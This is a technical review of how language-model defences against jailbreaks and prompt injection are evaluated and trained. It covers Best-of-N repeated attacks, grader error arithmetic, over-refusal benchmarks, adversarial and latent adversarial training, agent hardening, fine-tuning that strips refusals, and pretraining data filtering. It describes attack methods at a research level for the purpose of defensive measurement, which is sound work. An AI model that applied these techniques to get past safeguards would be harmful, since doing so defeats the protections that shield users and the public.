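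In the contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with no defence, and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard switched on. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Contestants varied widely in skill, and the prizes went to the shortest successful attacks, so anyone who had found a successful attack had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it. For human attackers, whether anyone succeeded is a more reliable measure than the share of submissions that did.

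The practical lesson is that a developer who had relied on this search alone would have missed nine weaknesses that people found.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

*P*(success within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

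If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. To limit that chance to 5% over 100 attempts, a developer needs to reduce *p* to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Real attempts depart from the formula in several ways, one of which is that requests differ in difficulty. For example, two lists of 100 requests could both have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every request on the first list has a 1% chance, 100 attempts at each will succeed on about 63 of them. If one request on the second list always works and the other 99 never do, 100 attempts at each will still succeed on only one.

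Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave many requests that had no real chance a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

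Attempts on the same request may also be too similar to count separately. If a model always picks its most likely token, sending the same prompt 100 times produces the same answer 100 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of attempts is meaningful only if the prompt or the system under attack varies between them. If an attacker learns from each failure, the formula instead underestimates their success, because later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones.

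The best-known measurement of how repeated attempts affect an attack's success comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes small random changes to the text of a harmful request and sends the results until one works. They tested 159 requests with up to 10,000 variations of each, and read the answers that their automatic grader flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The success rate was 41% with 100 variations and 78% with 10,000, compared with 89% for GPT-4o at 10,000. A run of 100 variations per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on about half the requests. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are now mainly useful for showing how success grows with the number of attempts.

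If every request had a 0.6% chance of success per attempt, the formula would give 45% after 100 attempts and virtually 100% after 1,000. The measured rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to 45% after 100 attempts but only 78% after 10,000, probably because some requests are much harder than others. The comparison is rough because the 0.6% is for plain requests and the attack alters them. With 500 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as plain ones. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Many of the jailbreaks they found had succeeded by chance, and a single retest would probably have missed them.

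Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = *a* × *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of variations, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated for each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 variations predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, so a forecast over a much longer range would be risky.

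Simply repeating a request is a hard baseline for any new jailbreak to beat. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each about 50 attempts per request, and the best succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues simply sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each at a high temperature and succeeded on 83%. The two experiments used different graders, so the five-point gap is only approximate. Many of the requests were also barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. Answers to such requests raise the attack success rate even though there is nothing wrong with giving them.

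### Graders and their errors

Grading by people is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a program. The simplest kind looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used such a grader on an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and it counted 96.0% of cases across three models as successes. The same attack scored 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Of eight attacks, it ranked first under the phrase-matching grader and last under the language model. When the researchers read one model's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

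Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that the choice of grader can also change which model looks safest. They sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open-weight models. One grader counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase or was very short. The other was a language model that sorted answers into harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against each model, by three measures.

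| Model | No refusal phrase | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models by the first measure and the safest by the last. Much of the difference arose because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes and Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones, so the program failed to recognise "I can't" as a refusal. At least 49 of the 102 attacks recorded as successful against the model had in fact met with refusals of this kind. Without them, its attack success rate would be about 21%.

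The language model's grades may be wrong too. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked them against human labels, and a non-expert's preliminary review found far less harm. The grader was also given only the first 500 characters of each answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rankings depend on the grader, but it doesn't show which of the seven models is most robust.

Chouldechova and colleagues work out how such errors distort a comparison. Let *r* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the measured rate is

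*t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose that attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and that the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the grader marks 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it marks 90% and 30% as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks worse, although the two are equally vulnerable and the grader is equally accurate on both. To rule this out, researchers need to know both error rates for each system and each attack.

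False alarms accumulate when a test collects many answers to each request. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false alarm rate would record a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 independent answers to each, even if every answer was harmless. They also sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The search for refusal phrases recorded a success on every request, and the language model grader did so on half of them. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

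Graders are also least reliable on the kind of text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares language model graders with human labels and finds that graders that do well on ordinary harmful text may not do well on answers that a model gives under attack. An automated attacker can make this worse because it keeps any text that scores highly, including text that fools the grader. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. Researchers can remove such false alarms by reading the apparent successes, but to find successes that the grader missed, they also need to read a sample of the apparent failures.

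### Harmless twins

A defence can get a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests. For example, a bookshop's assistant that refused to discuss any novel would never give away an ending, but it also couldn't help customers choose a novel. Testing it on everyday requests, such as questions about opening hours, might not expose the problem, because those are nothing like the requests it has learned to refuse.

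Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark deals with this by giving each adversarial prompt a harmless twin on a similar topic. If the adversarial prompt asks for a plan to repeat a historical crime, for example, the twin might ask for an account of what happened. The public set has 500 expert-written pairs on weapons, political violence and serious crime. Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer gives usable help, and three language models vote on each question. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a "yes". The over-refusal score is the percentage of twins that the model refuses. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean extension, gives the twins similar keywords as well, so a system that only reacts to alarming words will refuse both prompts.

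Both numbers are needed to compare the models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0, among the lowest and slightly better than the 16.0 of OpenAI's o3, but it refused 21.1% of the harmless twins, nearly three times o3's 7.4%. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% of the twins but had a risk score of 74.4.

More recently, developers have also reported both figures. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), adding a standard system message raised the model's safety score from 58.4 to 67.0 out of 100. With that message, the model answered 96.4% of the twins. The developer ran this test itself with a different grader, so its scores don't belong in Scale AI's ranking.

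The twins are deliberately borderline, so a model that refuses 21% of them will refuse a far smaller share of everyday requests. FORTRESS is also a static test with one prompt per attempt, so a low risk score on it, like GPT-5 Mini's perfect score on AgentDojo, doesn't prove that a model can resist an adaptive attacker.

For agents, the equivalent check is whether they can still complete ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defence, but 39% with PIGuard, the most robust detector. With PromptGuard it completed 72%, but 94% of the adaptive attacks got past the detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to an acceptable number of false alarms.

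### What a credible test reports

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both recommend ways to make success rates easier to interpret. Together with the results on adaptive attacks and false refusals, their advice suggests that a report on a defence should include:

- the complete system under test, with its system prompt, sampling settings and filters
- what the attacker could see, and whether they knew how the defence worked
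- the number of answers, separate searches and calls to other models, with success rates at several budgets
- the success rate of plain requests given the same number of attempts
- the definition of success, and the grader's errors against human labels for each system and type of attack
- false refusals on harmless twins, and performance on ordinary tasks
- how much the results vary when the researchers repeat the whole experiment

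Some recent work on defences comes closer to this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defence with six adaptive attacks, but on only 40 cases, because such attacks are expensive to run. Even if an attack failed in all 40 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be 7%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the policy, and the researchers measure how much useful work the agent still does. The protocol specifies in advance what either outcome would mean, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

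No number of failed attacks can prove that a defence is unbreakable, since a single working attack would refute the claim. Nasr and colleagues set evaluations a more modest aim, which is to try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. How much such a failure shows depends partly on the number of attempts. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. So 300 failures only just rule out a rate of 1%, at which an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed more often than not. This calculation also assumes that the attacker uses only methods the testers tried.

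The value of a failed attack as evidence also depends on how good the attacker is at finding weaknesses. In the 29 scenarios, the automated search missed 31% of the weaknesses that people found. Suppose a developer thinks a new defence has a 50% chance of having such a weakness, and the same search finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a weakness falls to 24%. If the developer had started at 90%, which is reasonable after seeing all twelve defences fail, it would fall only to 74%.

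## Training against an attacker inside the training loop

If a fair test needs an attacker who adapts to the model, training may need one too. Adversarial training provides one by attacking the current version of the model at every step. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and have measured its benefits and drawbacks there for almost a decade. Language models need a modified version, and there is much less evidence for it.

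### The objective and the algorithm

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim of training as a minimum over a maximum:

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss. The attacker can add any change δ from the set *S* to the image. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, *S* contains the changes that move each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one image. The expectation averages that loss over all images, and training looks for the weights that minimise this average.

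If training brought this average close to zero, then for almost every image, no allowed change would fool the network. That would include attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within *S*. Changes outside *S*, such as rotating the picture, could still fool it.

The training program alternates between attack and repair:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its allowed range.
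2. Compute how the loss changes with each colour value, and shift every value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Move any value that has left its range back to the edge. Repeat this several times (seven on CIFAR-10).
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

The attack in the first two steps is projected gradient descent. It may not find the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though a higher, isolated peak could still exist. The loss under attack fell steadily during training.

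Their network classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% correctly when the images were unaltered and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The last figure is low, but an ordinarily trained network does far worse. One that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* got every image wrong under a ten-step attack with the same limit.

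### Why a fixed list of attacks is weaker

A developer could instead collect a list of successful attacks and train on those. The highest loss on the list cannot exceed the highest loss over all of *S* and may be far lower, so a model can reach zero loss on the list and still be easy to attack. The list also starts to go out of date as soon as training begins, because each attack exploited the weights of an earlier model.

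Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained copy of their network and tested the adversarially trained one on the resulting images. It classified 86.0% of them correctly, almost as many as without any attack. When they ran the same seven-step attack directly on the adversarially trained network, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. A developer who tested only with images made by attacking the ordinary copy would have concluded that the network was almost perfectly robust.

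Fresh attacks don't help much either if they are too simple. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against an attack that takes one large step instead of several small ones. They computed the attack anew for each batch, but the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of images it produces. The networks did badly on unaltered images and had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Nasr and colleagues' results for language models trained on examples of attacks fit the same pattern.

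### The cost in computing and data

Every step of the inner attack needs its own pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the compute for each training iteration by nine.

Robust models may also need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple case in which each input is a list of *d* numbers. Inputs of one class scatter around a list μ and inputs of the other class around −μ. The entries of μ are about 1 in size, and the random noise in each number is much larger, about *d*<sup>1/4</sup>. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier that is wrong at most 1% of the time, because faint evidence from *d* numbers adds up. If an attacker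 may shift every number by ε, the number of examples *n* has to grow roughly in line with

ε² × √*d*

A rough calculation explains the square root. The classifier estimates μ by averaging its *n* examples, multiplies each number in a new input by the matching entry of the estimate, and adds up the results. An input of the right class contributes about *d* to this sum. The noise leaves an error of about *d*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n* in every entry of the estimate. An attacker who shifts each number by ε in the worst direction can therefore move the sum by about *d* × ε × *d*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n*. This stays below *d* only if *n* is greater than ε²√*d*, so a classifier for inputs with 100 times as many numbers needs about ten times as many examples.

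The theorem holds for every learning algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor, so a better training method would not remove the need for extra examples. But it covers only one distribution of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second case, every number in the input is +1 or −1 before the attack, and a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two needs no extra examples. Black-and-white images of digits resemble this case, which may be why researchers made digit classifiers robust fairly early.

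Colour photographs seem to be harder. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Researchers have since added artificial images to the training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million of them, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, and reached 74%.

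### The cost in accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case where robustness and ordinary accuracy depend on different features of the input. More data would not help in such a case.

Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It is robust because a small shift cannot turn +1 into −1. The many other features each lean only very slightly towards the label, but their average predicts it with more than 99% accuracy. These features are fragile because an attacker who shifts each one by twice its lean makes them all lean towards the wrong label. A classifier that relies on their average is then right less than 1% of the time.

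Now take any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy. The robust feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, and in those the classifier has to side with the fragile features nearly always. It can afford to follow the robust feature in at most a fifth of them, since a fifth of 5% already uses up its whole allowance of 1% errors. The attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, by turning the fragile features against a robust feature that is correct. To the classifier the two situations look identical, so it again follows the robust feature at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most

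0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

or 19%. In general, if the robust feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error is δ, the limit is *p*δ/(1 − *p*). At 96% ordinary accuracy it rises to 76%. A classifier that ignores the fragile features altogether is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. In this example, giving up four points of ordinary accuracy buys at least 76 points of robustness.

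The limit holds even with unlimited data. It also explains why ordinary training produces fragile models. A model rewarded only for accuracy will use any feature that helps, including those an attacker can easily reverse. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there are few training examples, most clearly on images of digits. The loss of accuracy appeared as they added more data.

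### Whether real images force the choice

A toy case shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but they may not conflict for photographs. Yang and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come to each other. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 in some colour value, so an attacker who may change each value by at most 8 cannot come close to turning one into the other. Three other image collections also had gaps of at least three times the usual attack limit, after a few duplicated or very noisy images were removed.

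Such a gap implies that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose the classes lie at least 2*r* apart and the classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than *r* leaves it less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the answer stays correct. Tsipras and colleagues' example has no such gap because its classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the images.

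This argument has two weaknesses. It depends on the distance to every possible image of a class, but Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between images in a finite collection. The proof also doesn't show how to train such a classifier. In their experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 43.5% under attack, although the network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% for one variant of adversarial training without reducing ordinary accuracy, but it slightly reduced robustness for the standard version.

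*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to what the toy case counts as an attack. It discusses an input whose robust feature already points to the wrong class. Once the attacker has shifted the other feature, both point to that class, so the result is not a proper adversarial example under the paper's definition.

A similar problem arises with real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer look like their original class to people. A network would then have to give some labels that people consider wrong to get a perfect score on this benchmark. Yang and colleagues' distances can't rule out such changes in appearance, because an altered photograph of a horse can be far from every photograph of a deer in the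 collection and still look more like a deer than a horse.

### What image classifiers achieve now

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table covers the three groups tested against attacks that can change each colour value only by a limited amount. The last column gives the average accuracy lost on unaltered images, counting only models whose exact architecture also has a published result with ordinary training.

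| Images and attack limit | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, attacked | Points lost to robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The losses are larger, from 12 to 29 points, when Bunzel compares each robust model with the best ordinary model of any design. Part of that difference comes from the older architectures that robustness researchers tend to use, so comparing models within one architecture gives a better estimate of the loss caused by robust training itself. The loss is common but varies a good deal, and two models did about 0.4 points better than their ordinary counterparts.

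The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% on attacked images, against a weaker attack. This progress has held up under a standard set of strong attacks, which is true of few defences for language models. But the best model still misclassifies a quarter of attacked images, even though the photographs are tiny, there are only ten possible answers, and the attacker is strictly limited.

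Mądry et al. and Bartoldson et al. trained their networks on attacked images throughout, so a late start cannot explain the remaining failures. Training this way from the beginning helped a great deal in this setting but did not solve the problem.

### From pixels to words

Three things make the method harder to apply to text. First, text is discrete. A program can adjust a pixel slightly along the gradient, but to change a word it has to try whole replacements. An attack on an image takes about ten steps, while Zou and colleagues' string search takes 256,000 queries. Covering 1,000 harmful requests would take 256 million queries, and the attacks would start to go out of date with the next update.

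Second, there is no agreed set *S* of allowed changes. A small change in an image's colour values almost always leaves the correct answer the same, but a small change in wording may not. "Who is the murderer?" and "Who is the author?" differ by one word, and the bookshop's assistant should refuse the first and answer the second. A request for the murderer's letter of apology shares almost no words with the first question, but answering it would reveal the same secret. If *S* contains only small edits, it leaves out most real jailbreaks, and if it contains all text, it is too large for the inner search to cover.

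Third, an attack on an image classifier can be checked against the image's known label, but an attack on a language model needs a grader to judge whether it succeeded. Training on the grader's mistakes can teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

One approach is to search for text attacks during fine-tuning and keep updating them as the model changes. R2D2, a model released with the HarmBench collection of attacks in 2024, is an early example. It has the advantage of training on real prompts, but only on the kinds of attack that the search can find in the time available.

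### Attacks on internal activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search through words. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the model's internal activations. Unlike words, these can change by small amounts, so gradients work as they do for images. The inner attack adds a vector *v* of length 1, scaled by a strength λ, to the activations *h* at some layer:

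*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The attack looks for a *v* that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The outer step then trains the model to refuse while *v* is still in place. The set of allowed changes again has a definite size, λ.

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways earlier methods find *v*. Some search for the vector that makes one prewritten harmful answer as likely as possible. Others take the average difference between activations on harmless and harmful requests, and use it so that later layers process a harmful request as if it were harmless. Both produce one vector at a time, and the model's answers under attack tend to be alike, whereas real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of answer, including role-play, code and other languages.

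Chen and colleagues therefore search for 64 vectors at once. They add each vector at layer 10 and record how the activations at layer 20 shift, averaged over eight harmful requests. These 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the attack maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones have a nuclear norm of 2. The method is "target-free" because the search doesn't specify what the model should say.

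After ten steps of this search, the program trains the model for 20 steps to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors. It also trains the model to keep its original answers to harmless requests, and it adjusts only a small set of added weights. In one ten-step run, the share of harmful answers under attack rose from 17% with random vectors to about 70%, so the inner attack became effective. Finding one vector takes 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.85 seconds for the method that aims at a prewritten answer, but the search needs about 64 times as much memory for activations.

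Chen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with seven jailbreak methods. A grading program scored how far each answer complied with the harmful request, so lower scores are safer. The table shows the average score over the seven methods, alongside the average for DAT, the earlier latent method with the best average on all three models. The last two columns show the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

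| Model | Harm score, original | Harm score, DAT | Harm score, target-free | False refusals, original | False refusals, target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The most telling result is for CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in a programming task. Earlier latent methods lowered Qwen's score only from 23.3 to about 19 or 20, while the new method lowered it to 6.3 without training on any such prompts. This is some evidence that varied attacks on activations can prepare a model for kinds of text that were absent from its safety training, though Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation gives reason to doubt that they would.

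With this training, the rate of false refusals roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral. On Qwen and Llama it was still lower than with earlier latent methods, which supports Chen and colleagues' view that the trade-off is favourable, but part of the gain in safety may come from greater caution in general. The training data included 1,000 borderline requests from the benchmark used to measure false refusals, though not the ones in the test, so false refusals could be more common on other material. Scores on academic tests fell by between 0.8 and 2.6 points.

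A second experiment gives more direct support for putting an attacker in the loop. Chen and colleagues trained copies of Qwen on the same data with no inner attack, with one vector aimed at a fixed answer, with the 64 most varied vectors out of 512, and with all 512. The copy trained without attacks learned its training examples fastest and was the easiest to jailbreak. The copy trained with one vector was harder to jailbreak, and the copies trained with 64 and 512 were the hardest, with little difference between those two. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. Their result shows that going from 64 to 512 vectors added little, but a test of variety would also need a copy trained on 64 similar vectors.

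These tests are weaker than the ones that image classifiers now have to pass. All seven jailbreak methods date from before this defence, so none of them exploits the way it works. Methods that search for a prompt are a strong test only when researchers rerun them from scratch against each defended model. The method that revises its prompts after each answer had the highest score of the seven on both Qwen and Mistral, at more than 11, and an attacker with a larger budget might do better. The main experiments on Qwen also used an attack strength and batch size that had done best in earlier trials on jailbreaks, which may make the defence look more effective on that model than it is. The tests therefore don't yet show that the defence would hold a determined attacker to a score of 4.

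The inner attack can produce activations that no prompt would cause, and training against those may waste effort or make the model overcautious. It can also miss activations that real prompts cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors explores only straight-line changes around the model's current state, while real jailbreaks probably have a more complicated structure. A small loss over every vector of strength λ would therefore guarantee nothing about text, whereas the same result for images would at least cover the attacks in *S*.

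### Hardening commercial agents

Prompt injection suits adversarial training better than jailbreaking does in two respects. The attacker controls only the outside content, so the user's request stays the same. Success is also easier to check, because it depends on whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email. A developer can train a program to write injections by running the agent on them in a simulated mailbox or browser and rewarding the program whenever the agent obeys. The developer can then train the agent on the injections that worked.

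Google published an account of hardening its agents, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, in May 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it hardens its browser agent, Atlas, with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike a fixed list of injections, such an attacker can generate new ones as the agent improves.

If the in-house attacker succeeds less often after training, the agent may have become better at resisting injections in general. Or it may have learned to resist only that attacker's methods, as Mądry and colleagues' networks did with the one-step attack. Developers can find out which happened by testing the agent against attackers that weren't involved in the training.

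In one outside measurement, reported five months after Google's account, Nasr and colleagues found that their search succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. Hardening could still make attacks slower and more expensive without making any of them impossible. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to attack a hardened and an unhardened copy of the same model and compare the time and money each success took.

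## What pretraining data, model size and reasoning time contribute

Hardening a model before release is of little use if an attacker can undo it afterwards. Outsiders can retrain open-weight models and run them without external safeguards, so these models are the hardest test of whether a developer can build in robustness earlier, through the choice of training data or model size. A hosted model can also gain robustness from the time it spends reasoning before it answers, which can be changed after training.

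### How fine-tuning removes refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that further training on a handful of harmful examples largely removed the refusals of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, though less. Both results make sense if safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer.

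In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the most capable models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. They trained each model to respond to a particular jailbreak and then used that jailbreak on 60 harmful requests. On a scale from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1, the strongest version of the attack scored close to the maximum on nearly every model. Jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant, but with this attack three of four OpenAI models did about as well as before on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better after fine-tuning, so vulnerability to jailbreak prompts and vulnerability to fine-tuning seem to be related. In several cases, newer models were easier to attack than older ones.

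Several groups have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, applies adversarial training to the weights. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, and training then changes the original so that such fine-tuning achieves less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAR's developers ran attacks of up to 500 steps, where one step is one update of the weights. It adds that two later groups found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning, and that the protected models wrote less fluently and did worse on unrelated tasks. It also reports that attackers could undo the other published safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. In mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues knew of no method proven robust.

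### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that refuses to share knowledge still has it. A developer can instead try to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge. If the bookshop's assistant has never read the last chapter, it can't reveal the murderer, however cleverly a customer asks.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered knowledge related to biological weapons out of pretraining data. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled texts, could check the rest and remove only those that contained the unwanted knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

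The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The "strong" filter dropped every document that the search had flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion it kept the flagged documents that the classifier approved.

To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they set aside 405 items that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed scores on general tests.

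To check whether a model scored low only because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on nearly 100,000 documents in that format. Both improved by about two points, and the gap of nearly ten points between them remained.

The next tests were fine-tuning attacks, which trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted these attacks for more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. The main safeguard used for comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it reads dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

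An attack may still be cheap even if its cost rises tenfold. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about ten hours on a single processor and cost around $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. A collection of dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects best against attackers who lack the expertise to gather the missing material. Nobody has yet measured how good that material has to be for the attack to work.

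### When the knowledge is in the prompt

Filtering fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. The bookshop's assistant can correctly name the culprit in a novel if a customer pastes in the last chapter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but trivial with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Models with circuit breaking still answered poorly, so this later safeguard covered a gap that filtering had left. But an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary defeated every combination of defences.

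O'Brien and colleagues argue that a search tool may add little danger here, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. This argument is less reassuring if the attacker has the paper but can't understand or apply it. The experiment doesn't show how much a filtered model would help such a person, because picking an answer out of a summary is much easier than planning laboratory work from it.

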